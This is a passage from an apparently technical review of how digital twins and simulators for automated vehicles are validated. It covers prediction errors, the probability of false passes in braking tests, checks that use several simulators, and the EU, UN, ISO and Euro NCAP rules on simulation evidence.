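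The Transformer had the smallest final displacement error after 1 s, at 0.119 m, followed by the LSTM and then the filter, which cannot anticipate turns. The Transformer kept adjusting some of its parameters to the new intersection during the test. Without this adjustment, its error was 0.135 m. Adding random errors of 5 cm to each coordinate of the observed positions raised the Transformer's error to 0.180 m. The test used recorded drone data, which has no network delay, so these errors are for the predictor alone and not for a complete live twin.

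The ranking changed when Makvandi and colleagues measured the error in predicted radio signals in simulated Vancouver traffic. By that measure, the simple filter did better than the LSTM because it predicted the vehicles' headings more accurately. A vehicle's heading affects how it reflects and blocks radio waves, but final displacement error does not measure heading.

The rest of the AdaPTwin evaluation also uses simulated traffic, with a more detailed simulation as the reference. The twin normally takes 0.8 s per decision, and every ten minutes it selects the most detailed radio simulation that fits into one second. A more thorough search for the best settings took 44 s per decision. By then many vehicles had left and others had arrived, and 64% of vehicles lacked an adequate connection, compared with 1% for the faster method.

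*Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (Chao, Haß and colleagues, 2026) uses the twin to train a predictor. Roadside sensors recorded about 90 minutes of traffic at a Munich intersection. An LSTM predicted the next 1 to 5 s of each road user's movement from the previous 2 s. The training losses penalised position errors, predictions far from the lane centres in the twin's map, and predictions that came too close to each other. Because these penalties apply only in training, they add no delay during use.

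Chao and colleagues report that the additional penalties reduced the average displacement error of 5 s predictions from 2.84 to 2.27 m. For 2 s predictions, their text and results table contradict each other. The text gives an improvement from 0.97 to 0.79 m, while the table lists 0.55 m without the penalties and 0.94 m with them. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it is unclear whether the twin's map helps. Chao and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty for close encounters compares positions measured from different starting points, so it does not reflect real distances between vehicles. All of these results come from recorded data.

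Fu and colleagues tested collision warnings by placing 232 virtual pedestrians among cars whose positions came from the real New York intersection. The twin predicted 66 of the 68 simulated collisions, but it also gave 45 false alarms, about 40% of its warnings. As in other tests with replayed traffic, the cars could not brake, so some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on the street.

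### A bound for a twin with partial updates

A twin of a busy intersection may not have the bandwidth to update every road user in every cycle. In *A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving*, the twin asks the connected vehicles only for the road users that matter most to its plans. A theorem limits how far these plans can be from those of an ideal twin with complete and instant information. For N vehicles, the expected squared differences between the two sets of plans add up to at most

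Σ over road users j of [ α(j) + N·L²·(2η + 2·Δ(j)²·δ²) ]

- α(j) measures how much the plans depend on which manoeuvre road user j chooses.
- Δ(j) is the number of frames since the last update about j.
- δ limits how far apart two possible manoeuvres can move the twin's description of j in one frame.
- η limits the error from compressing the messages.
- L limits how strongly a plan reacts to a change in the twin's description of the scene.

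The term with Δ is 25 times as large after five frames without an update as after one. The twin may therefore request an update on a road user either because an uncertain manoeuvre would change the plans or because its information about that road user is old.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that road users' manoeuvres are statistically independent and that their effects on a plan add up without interacting. Intersections violate both, because one driver often goes because another yields. The theorem also assumes that the twin's simulation does not enlarge existing differences and that the planner reacts smoothly. A planner that switches between braking and changing lane at a threshold does not react smoothly. Finally, the theorem compares two twins, so it does not limit how far a plan can be from a real vehicle's path.

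The experiments used nuScenes recordings of real traffic and a simulated dataset, without a live connection. The method's planning error was 24% lower than with a method in which vehicles compress and send everything they detect. When the researchers chose road users at random instead, the average displacement error rose from 1.46 to 1.80 m, so much of the benefit came from choosing which road users to ask about.

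### Checking past predictions against what happened

Unlike a simulation run before the drive, a live twin can check its predictions soon after making them. The program stores each prediction and compares it with the measured position once the predicted time has passed, which gives a continuous measurement of its error. Pegurri and colleagues' twin uses such comparisons to correct constant offsets in signal strength, and AdaPTwin's predictor uses them to adapt to a new intersection.

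The stream can also show that a predictor no longer suits the conditions. Guo and Su (2026) note in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* that such failures are often silent. At a snow-covered intersection, for example, the predicted paths may look plausible and the predictor's uncertainty may not rise, even though its accuracy has collapsed.

A single alarm threshold does not work well, because errors also jump in normal traffic. Guo and Su found in three datasets of recorded driving that errors alternate between a low mode in routine traffic and a high mode in complicated situations. The probability of switching modes at each time step was 0.15 to 0.32 on motorways and 0.5 to 0.9 in cities. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore assigns each error to one of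 these two modes and uses a separate threshold for each.

Guo and Su instead compare whole blocks of consecutive errors with the pattern from normal driving. If D(k) is the difference between block k and the normal pattern, the detector keeps a running total:

W(k) = max(0, W(k−1) + D(k) − ζ)

It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. The constant ζ cancels ordinary variation, so W stays near zero in normal traffic and climbs after a lasting change. If ζ is 0.2 and D rises to 0.5 after a change, W grows by 0.3 per block and passes a threshold of 1 after four blocks. A threshold of 2 would cause fewer false alarms, but the alarm would come after seven blocks.

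When Guo and Su tuned the detector to catch 95% of the changes, it also flagged 24% of normal cases in the motorway data, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier method flagged 36%, 43% and 51%. These false-alarm rates are still high for a system that would hand control back to a driver at every alarm.

The check is most useful for changes that last, such as rain, a heavier load, worn tyres or a badly calibrated sensor, but it comes too late for a single sudden event. A twin can score a 5 s prediction in full only 5 s later, when a car at 25 m/s has driven 125 m. If the detector then needs four one-second blocks, the car drives another 100 m.

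Comparing only the first part of each prediction is faster but misses errors that grow with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² puts a twin 2.5 m off after 5 s but only 2.5 cm off after half a second, which is about the accuracy of good satellite positioning.

Comparing a twin's predictions with live measurements does not reveal every error. If the same faulty sensor supplies both the starting position and the later measurement, a constant offset cancels out. A twin that intervenes also changes the outcome it was predicting. If it warns of a collision and the driver brakes, no collision follows, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish a successful warning from a false alarm. Evaluators can either score the prediction only up to the warning or simulate what would have happened without it, but that simulation again depends on the model under test.

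## When a path error makes a safety decision wrong

A collision warning and a pass in a simulated test are both yes-or-no decisions based on a predicted path. Whether a path error changes such a decision depends on the safety margin. If a twin predicts that a car will stop 5 m in front of a pedestrian, the car will still stop in time with an error of 1 m, but if the predicted gap is 0.5 m, the same error could mean that the real car hits the pedestrian.

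### An emergency stop from 50 km/h

Suppose a car and its twin begin an emergency stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) at the same place and instant. The twin is set to brake at 8 m/s², but on this road the real car manages only 7 m/s². Braking at a constant rate a from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the twin stops in 12.1 m and the real car in 13.8 m.

The twin stops 1.0 m short of a pedestrian and passes the test. The pedestrian is therefore 13.06 m from the point where braking began. The real car's speed at that distance d follows from

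speed² = v² − 2·a·d = 192.9 − 2·7·13.06 = 10.1

which gives 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. The twin has produced a false pass.

The extra stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a braking error that is harmless at low speed can be serious at high speed. In each row of the table, the twin stops 1.0 m short of the pedestrian.

| Speed | Twin's stopping distance | Real stopping distance | Real outcome |
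|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.0 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 13.8 m | Hits the pedestrian at 11 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 35.3 m | Hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 55.1 m | Hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h |

Below 38 km/h, the extra distance is shorter than the predicted clearance and the twin's verdict is correct.

An average path error would not reveal the problem. With no pedestrian in the way, the twin's average displacement error (ADE) over the two seconds of braking from 50 km/h is 0.65 m. If the recording also contains 18 s of steady driving that the twin reproduces exactly, the ADE over the whole recording falls to about 6.5 cm.

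### How often a predicted pass is wrong

Real stops vary with the road, the tyres and the load, so the error differs from run to run. Let m be the clearance that the twin predicts, and let the error be the real clearance minus the predicted one, with mean b and standard deviation σ. A false pass occurs when m is positive but m plus the error is zero or less. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability is

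P(false pass) = Φ(−(m + b)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the real car ends up 0.3 m closer to the obstacle than predicted on average (b = −0.3 m) with a spread of σ = 0.4 m, a predicted clearance of 1.0 m gives Φ(−1.75), or 4%. At 0.5 m it gives Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

The table compares this twin with one that has no bias and one that has half the spread.

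| Predicted clearance | b = −0.3 m, σ = 0.4 m | b = 0, σ = 0.4 m | b = −0.3 m, σ = 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 55% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.5 m | 31% | 11% | 16% |
| 1.0 m | 4% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 m | 0.1% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |

At a predicted clearance of 0.25 m, halving the spread of the path error makes the twin slightly worse, because the bias alone removes the clearance and a smaller spread makes the real car more likely to hit the obstacle.

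Engineers can use the formula to set a stricter pass rule. If they want at most a 1% chance of a false pass at any predicted clearance they accept, the clearance predicted by this twin must be at least 0.3 + 2.33 × 0.4 = 1.23 m. This rule rejects runs with a predicted clearance of 1.0 m, although 96% of them would be safe in reality.

A test programme's overall false-pass rate can be low even when the rate is high among scenarios near the safety limit. Suppose a programme has 1,000 scenarios with a predicted clearance of 3 m and 50 with 0.5 m. The formula predicts about 15 false passes, all among the 50. That is 1.5% of the whole programme but 31% of the scenarios near the limit.

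### Errors in ordinary driving and errors near the limit

The normal distribution is convenient because engineers can estimate its two parameters from a few dozen runs, but the result depends on rare large errors that those runs may not contain.

Suppose that in 2% of runs a wet patch brings the car a further 2 m closer to the obstacle. Fitting one normal curve to a large set of runs gives b = −0.34 m and σ = 0.49 m. At a predicted clearance of 2.0 m, the formula then gives a false-pass probability of 0.03%. The true probability is 1.5%, almost fifty times as high, and almost all of it comes from the wet-patch runs.

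The choice of drives used to estimate b and σ matters even more. In the braking example, the twin and the real car behave identically as long as the software asks for no more than 7 m/s². An engineer could therefore find no braking error in thousands of hours of ordinary driving and still mispredict an emergency stop. Averages over mixed drives, such as Waabi's realism score, have the same weakness. The estimates are useful for a safety decision only if they come from manoeuvres of the same kind, at similar speeds and with similarly small clearances.

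Fremont and colleagues tested a car against a dummy pedestrian in 23 track runs, which allow a rough check of the formula. The real distances were on average 1.5 m larger than the simulated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.8 m. With these values, and with m measured from their 2.5 m safety limit, the formula gives an expected 1.0 false passes in the 15 runs that the twin had marked safe, and one occurred.

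The formula fits the eight runs marked unsafe less well, predicting about five false alarms when there were three. The twin's errors were smaller and less scattered in those runs than in the others, so a single b and σ do not describe both groups. The test also favors the formula, which uses values estimated from the same 23 runs.

### What each kind of mistake costs

In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that false passes create unjustified confidence and that false alarms lead engineers to look for faults in the simulator instead of the driving software. The harm of a false pass is more direct, since the software may go on to a track or public road with the fault still in it. False passes are also harder to find. Engineers usually investigate a simulated failure and may discover that it was a false alarm, but they have no particular reason to investigate one pass among thousands.

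False alarms can also reduce safety. An engineer who tries to fix software that was never faulty may make it worse, for instance by causing it to brake so early that the car behind has to brake hard. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore a twin's correct warnings.

A stricter pass rule reduces false passes but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a smaller spread of errors or more evidence about individual cases. A general correction for the whole twin may not work either. When Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a small car, one scenario produced false alarms for one driving system and false passes for the other.

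### Two simulators that must agree

One source of further evidence is a second simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, proposed "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that stand in for a twin when engineers do not have one. They tested the idea on neural networks that steer a car along a lane:

1. They trained each network on images from both simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and from the twin of a 1:16 Donkey Car.
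2. In each simulator, a search program generated roads and favoured those on which the car came close to leaving its lane.
3. The researchers ran every road in the other simulator as well, and grouped the roads into cells by number of bends and sharpest curvature.
4. For each cell, they multiplied the two simulators' failure rates. The product is high only if the car often fails in both.
5. They ran the same roads in the Donkey Car twin and checked how well the product predicted its failures.

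On roads with three bends and a curvature of 0.25, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG. The product of the two results was zero, and the car did not fail in the twin either, so the rule had removed a false alarm. On roads with one sharp bend, the car failed every time in both simulators and half the time in the twin.

The researchers tested three networks, each in two versions, one trained on the simulators' own images and the other on images that a second network had altered to look like photographs. The search generated 10,260 roads. The table shows how the failure rates in each simulator, or the product of those rates, correlate with the failure rates in the twin.

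| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulator images | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Dave-2, altered images | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, simulator images | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chauffeur, altered images | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, simulator images | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Epoch, altered images | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The product had a higher correlation than both simulators in four of the six cases, though in one of those the difference was very small. Averaged over all six, its correlation was only 0.01 higher than the better simulator's and 0.09 higher than the worse one's. The product is therefore mainly useful to an engineer who does not know which simulator is better, because it avoids most of the loss from choosing the wrong one.

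In the last row, the product did worse than either simulator. For that network, though, it was the best predictor on a second measure, which rates how well the predictions separate failing cells from the rest.

The reference was also a simulator, the digital twin of the Donkey Car. Biagiola and colleagues justify using it because Stocco and colleagues found that the real car and the twin had similar steering distributions. But 29% of the twin's passes were false, so agreement with the twin is weaker evidence than agreement with the real car.

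Multiplying the failure rates also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real failures. If one simulator correctly shows a failure and the other misses it, the product is zero and the combined prediction misses it too. Biagiola and colleagues chose the rule because real test time is scarce and they wanted to spend little of it on false alarms. An engineer more worried about missed failures would instead investigate every road on which either simulator shows a failure.

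In an invented example, two simulators each miss 20% of real failures and wrongly report a failure in 10% of safe cases, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures missed | Safe cases reported as failures |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails, no second one used | 20% | 10% |
| Both simulators fail | 36% | 1% |
| At least one simulator fails | 4% | 19% |

### When two simulators share a mistake

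The 4% in the last row holds only if the simulators miss failures independently. If half of each simulator's misses come from a shared cause, together they miss 11% of real failures. If all the misses come from a shared cause, the second simulator catches none of the failures the first one misses, and the figure is 20%.

Two simulators can easily share a cause of error. If engineers enter the same optimistic braking value of 8 m/s² into both, the simulated car will stop 1.0 m short of the pedestrian in each, and both results will be wrong. The simulators may also leave out the same effect, such as the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels, or share program code. The Udacity and Donkey Car simulators both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, while BeamNG lets its structure bend. Biagiola and colleagues chose their pair partly for this difference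 in physics, but they gave the roads in both simulators the same look, so comparing the two could not reveal an error caused by that look.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures found in two simulators also occur in a third. Their method, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators and steers its search towards roads where the car fails in both. The researchers then re-ran a selection of these shared failures five times in the third simulator, and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times.

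On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. The 47% comes from a harder test, because those failures had to recur in two other simulators instead of one.

The averages hide large differences between simulator pairs and between driving networks. With Dave-2, 99% of the failures on which BeamNG and Donkey Car agreed also occurred in Udacity, but only 55% of those on which BeamNG and Udacity agreed also occurred in Donkey Car. With a third network, TCP, which also receives planned waypoints, agreement between BeamNG and Donkey Car was matched in Udacity only 25% of the time. A pair that is reliable for one network may therefore be unreliable for another.

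Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect of the driving software. They did not test this on a real car, and all three simulators can share an optimistic or pessimistic assumption. Their validation also covers only reported failures, so it does not measure how many real failures the simulators jointly missed, which is the number needed to assess false passes.

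### The same path for different reasons

A twin that closely reproduces one real drive may still mispredict the next. Suppose a network steers by the lane markings in reality, but in the twin it steers by the sharp edge between grey road and flat green grass. On most roads the markings run parallel to the edge, so the paths match. At a motorway exit, the edge turns off while the markings of the main lane continue, so the virtual car leaves the motorway while the real one stays on it.

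Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, propose a measure for this problem, which they call Decisive Feature Fidelity. Their own example is a program that steers 20° to the left in both worlds, in reality because of a pedestrian and in simulation because of a road sign. The measure works on pairs of camera images:

1. Take a real image and a simulated copy of the same scene.
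2. For each image, search for the smallest change that would alter the network's output.
3. Map where in the image those changes lie. These are the parts on which the output depends.
4. Average each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compare the two grids.

The distance between the grids is

D = (1/256) · Σ over cells p of (M_real(p) − M_sim(p))²

A small D means that the network relied on similar parts of both images.

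Safaei and colleagues used 2,126 image pairs from KITTI, a collection of real road recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of those drives along the same camera path. They tested three networks, one each for predicting the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In the held-out test pairs, agreement between a network's outputs for the two images was only weakly related to D. The rank correlations were −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines, where 0 means no relation. In one pair, they adjusted the simulated image until the drivable-area network's outputs agreed better. The difference in output fell by 74%, but D rose by 16%.

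A weak correlation could mean that outputs agree for different reasons or that D is mostly noise. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network, but the distance D was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch, and that copy's map was concentrated on the patch. D can therefore detect a known shift in what the steering network relies on, but a similar experiment did not work for the other two networks.

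In the same work, 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%) combined good agreement in appearance and output with a large difference in what the network relied on. If that agreement and that difference were unrelated, the researchers' rule would still have flagged 13.5%, so most of these cases are what chance alone would produce. The researchers also repeated the calculation using a second method of finding the decisive parts of an image. The two methods ranked the pairs similarly for drivable area, with a correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). The first study had reported an improvement from using D to tune an image generator, but the later study could not reproduce it with ten retrained generators.

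An engineer also cannot tell from a single distance what to repair. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the decisive parts by type of object. For the steering network, terrain, walls and sky carried more weight in simulated images than in real ones, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings carried less. A developer could start by changing how the simulator draws those objects. The pass thresholds come from the 90th and 95th percentiles of earlier pairs, so a pass means only that a pair is about as similar as most others from the same simulator. The researchers state that the thresholds are not safety guarantees.

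None of the three studies had a car drive a path. The networks received single images, and their outputs did not affect the next image. Different visual evidence could plausibly lead to a different path on the next road, but the studies did not measure this.

A strong objection to this whole approach is that a safety claim concerns outcomes, such as whether the car hits the pedestrian. If the real car and its twin have the same safety outcome in enough independent and varied cases, it does not matter whether the software used the lane markings or the grass. The sampling bound of Akella and colleagues works this way and requires no knowledge of why a model is wrong. Evidence from outcomes also avoids the uncertainty in methods that try to explain a neural network. Safaei and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that whether a vehicle is safe enough needs a separate assessment that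 does not rely on their measure.

The reply holds only if the cases cover the conditions people will drive in, including those near the limit. Serious accidents are too rare to supply enough comparisons, and a software update can make earlier ones out of date. When comparisons are missing or outdated, a difference in what the software relies on may indicate where the next disagreement will occur, before anyone has driven there.

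Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure only as a warning. A large distance is a reason to examine a scene by hand or not to trust the simulated result, but a small distance removes one concern without showing that the result will hold on the road.

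## What approval authorities ask a simulation to show

Before a manufacturer can sell an automated vehicle in the European Union, a public authority checks the vehicle type against legal requirements, a procedure called type approval. Real cars cannot be tested in every dangerous situation, so part of the evidence comes from simulation, and the authority has to decide how far to trust it. The manufacturer proposes and justifies a tolerance for the difference between simulated and real results, as EU law does not set one. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers but does not approve them, publishes numerical limits for this difference.

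### The EU's credibility assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a defined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. One part of it deals with the "virtual toolchain", meaning all the simulation programs that contribute to the evidence. Validating the toolchain against the real world is compulsory and works roughly as follows:

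1. The manufacturer states what the simulation is meant to test, what it assumes and where its limits lie.
2. It chooses the quantities to compare. The regulation's examples include positions, speeds and accelerations over time, time to collision, the start of braking and the rate at which sensors detect objects.
3. It sets a threshold for the agreement between simulated and real results, and justifies this tolerance for the purpose of the test.
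4. It compares the two in a set of scenarios and shows that the results meet the threshold.
5. It estimates how uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model affects the results, and adds safety margins where needed.
6. It documents all this in a "simulation handbook" for the authority.

The quantities in step 2 are only examples, so a manufacturer could validate its toolchain on speed and braking without comparing positions. The manufacturer may also validate the vehicle model, the sensor models and the complete system separately, and under the regulation need not validate all three. Checking only the parts can mislead, as Pan and colleagues found with their actuator models.

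The regulation sets no number because the same framework has to serve very different driving features and types of simulation. Instead, the assessment determines whether a toolchain is fit for its purpose and defines an envelope within which the manufacturer may use it. A simulator could therefore be acceptable for parking at walking pace but not for motorway driving. The depth of the assessment depends on how badly people could be hurt if the simulated result is wrong, and on how much that result influences the driving system. The safety margins in step 5 follow the same logic.

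The manufacturer must choose validation scenarios that are sufficient to show that the toolchain performs the same way outside them. A manufacturer can show that it tested a wide range of conditions, but no experiment can prove that the error stays the same beyond them. Aertssen and colleagues' Nissan Leaf model, for example, lost accuracy just beyond the range they had fitted it to.

The approval authority must assess the documents and may choose to run physical tests of the complete toolchain. It must not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's expertise with its own. The manufacturer must keep every version of the toolchain used to produce approval evidence, so that the authority can trace a result to the software that produced it.

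Every year after approval, the manufacturer has to report evidence that the system's safety in use is consistent with the authority's earlier assessment. This could show that a simulation was too optimistic, but only after people have been riding in the vehicles.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment by the European Commission, added requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h but did not change the simulation rules. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking. Those criteria concern how safely the car parks, so the manufacturer must still justify how far the simulation may differ from reality.

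### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's type approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the draft will be considered legally adopted after six months and enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

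Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and it has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, each party to the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

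Both versions rely mainly on a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online record of vehicle rule-making, reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts gave these more weight than strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also finds no reliance on explicit performance metrics, but significant weight on whether the tests are credible.

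Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, reports that the draft global regulation requires them to describe each toolchain's scope, assumptions, limitations and uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so gains from stricter demands on simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) independently supports one part of this account, listing a late amendment to the regulation that requires manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

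The UN rules effectively require a comparison of the two results, because a manufacturer can't explain a discrepancy without one. None of these accounts lists quantities that must be compared or gives a numerical tolerance. The manufacturer apparently has to argue that the difference is small enough, and whoever assesses the safety case has to accept or reject the argument.

Under Regulation No. 185, that is the approval authority or a technical service it appoints. The global regulation must also work in countries without type approval, and the same late amendment removed a reference to approval authorities from one of its paragraphs.

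The assessor also runs confirmatory tests. A European Commission explanation of the draft, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, allows these to be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Virtual tests are weaker evidence if the assessor runs them on the manufacturer's own simulator, because a simulator that overestimates the car's braking will give stopping distances that are too short in every new scenario.

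Guidance on how to apply both regulations, including what evidence to provide about test environments, went to the forum in November 2026. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A new series of workshops on putting the rules into practice began in October, with the international carmakers' association OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection bodies, as joint secretaries.

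According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has also asked for a review of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, partly because their behaviour is hard to reproduce. Poor reproducibility would complicate any paired test.

### An ISO scheme for judging the simulator

Neither the EU nor the UN rules come with an agreed procedure for deciding whether a simulator is good enough. ISO published one on 7 October 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, dated 5 November, describes ISO/PAS 34506:2026 as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It assesses an environment at three levels:

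- performance, or how good the simulation environment is
- process, or how its developers built it
- usage, or how engineers apply it

The last level matters because even an accurate simulator gives misleading results when engineers use it for conditions it does not cover. The EU regulation similarly requires manufacturers to show that the people who run the simulations and those who validate them are competent.

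The scheme covers open-loop and closed-loop test environments. It does not cover the validation of individual models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models, or the performance of the driving system itself (ISO, 2026). The twin's motion model therefore needs separate evidence. Older ISO standards provide tolerance bands for a few manoeuvres, such as a steady circle. The public scope refers to "criteria and procedures" but gives no quantities or tolerances, so it is unclear from the scope whether the scheme compares trajectories or sets a limit in metres.

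Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick Manufacturing Group at the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, led the work. Transport Canada funded the research behind it. Vehicle developers, including Wayve, also took part. Wayve's policy lead, Daniel Quirke, told Highways News that he hoped the standard would be extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

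Developers know where simulators fail, and a scheme written without them could easily demand the wrong things. They also have an interest in criteria that their own simulators can meet. A university and a government department led the scheme, which offsets this to some extent, but it is unclear how much each participant influenced the criteria. An approval authority still has the final say, because a manufacturer can use the scheme to support its evidence under Regulation No. 185 but must also meet the regulation's own requirements.

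### Euro NCAP's numerical limits

Euro NCAP tests how well cars avoid crashes by braking, warning the driver or steering back into the lane. Each test scenario has a grid of cases with different speeds and positions. Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to use simulation to predict the results for the grid, under the protocol in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). They first compare their simulation with their own track tests. After they submit their predictions, Euro NCAP runs randomly chosen cases on a track and compares the results with the predictions.

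| Group of scenarios | Time to collision when braking starts | Time to collision at the warning | Impact speed | Other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving towards a road user ahead | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s | Remaining distance ±1.0 m |
| Turning across another's path | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s | none |
| Crossing traffic and pedestrians | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | ±1.0 m/s | none |
| Leaving the lane | none | none | none | Distance to lane edge ±0.2 m |

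The limits apply to the difference between the track and simulation results. In the three braking groups, the longitudinal acceleration curve must also score at least 0.5 on the ISO scale. This threshold is low, since Pan and colleagues' worst score was 0.72. In the outer part of the grid, the "extended range", only the curve score applies. Euro NCAP prints all these values in square brackets because it still has to confirm them with more data.

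Euro NCAP shifts the curves in time before scoring them, so that braking starts at the same moment in both. Any delay still shows up in the time to collision, which has a separate limit.

At least 75% of the track checks in a group must meet the criteria. If too few do, the manufacturer may be able to simulate again, and otherwise Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for that group. The outcome depends partly on luck when there are few checks. With eight checks, a simulation that meets the criteria in 60% of cases would pass about a third of the time, and one that meets them in 90% would pass 96% of the time.

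The manufacturer may simplify the vehicle dynamics and assume perfect perception, meaning that the virtual car recognises every object within its sensors' field of view. Detection errors therefore appear only on the track. The protocol compares the listed outcomes rather than whole paths, so a position error counts only if it changes one of those outcomes.

This detects the false pass in the emergency stop from 50 km/h, because the real car's impact speed of 3.2 m/s is more than three times the permitted difference. A smaller false pass could go undetected. If the twin stops 0.9 m short of the pedestrian and the real car touches the pedestrian at just under 1 m/s (3.6 km/h), the differences in distance and speed are both within the limits.

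### Should the limit be fixed?

The rules differ most in who decides how large an error is acceptable.

| Rules | Comparison with real tests | Quantities | Tolerance | Who sets the tolerance | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Required | Chosen by the manufacturer | No number | The manufacturer, with a justification | Approval authority, physical tests optional |
| UN R185 and GTR 26 | Required in effect | No published list | No published number | Apparently the manufacturer | Approval authority under R185, varies by country under GTR 26 |
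| ISO/PAS 34506 | Part of judging performance | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope | Manufacturers, technical services or authorities can apply it |
| Euro NCAP | Required | Fixed list | Fixed numbers | Euro NCAP | Euro NCAP, on a track |

Fixed limits make results comparable. If two manufacturers each declare their simulators accurate enough, a reader can't tell whether one accepted errors of 0.3 m and the other 2 m. Waabi has also called for a single agreed measure. Fixed limits also stop a manufacturer from adjusting the threshold to fit its own results. A team whose largest error is 0.9 m can easily justify a threshold of 1 m. The EU regulation places the choice of threshold in the analysis stage, before validation, but its simulation rules do not require the manufacturer to submit it to the authority before the comparison drives.

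One objection to a fixed limit is that it can't suit every manoeuvre. Euro NCAP's limit for the remaining distance, for example, is 1.0 m. If a twin brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h, the real car stops within 1 m of it only by braking at 7.4 m/s² or more. From 30 km/h, 6.5 m/s² is enough, and from 10 km/h, 2.6 m/s². The limit is therefore strict at the highest speeds but almost meaningless at the lowest, where only the score for the acceleration curve might reveal the fault. In an open-loop prediction over 5 s, however, a 1 m limit would require the acceleration to be right to within 0.08 m/s², which is more accuracy than most safety decisions need.

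Fixed limits also encourage another kind of tuning. Euro NCAP publishes its grid, so a manufacturer can adjust its simulator until it reproduces those cases. Choosing the checks at random doesn't prevent this, because every check comes from the same grid. This does little harm to a rating based on that grid, but matching those cases would be much weaker evidence for an approval that covers all the roads where a driverless vehicle will operate.

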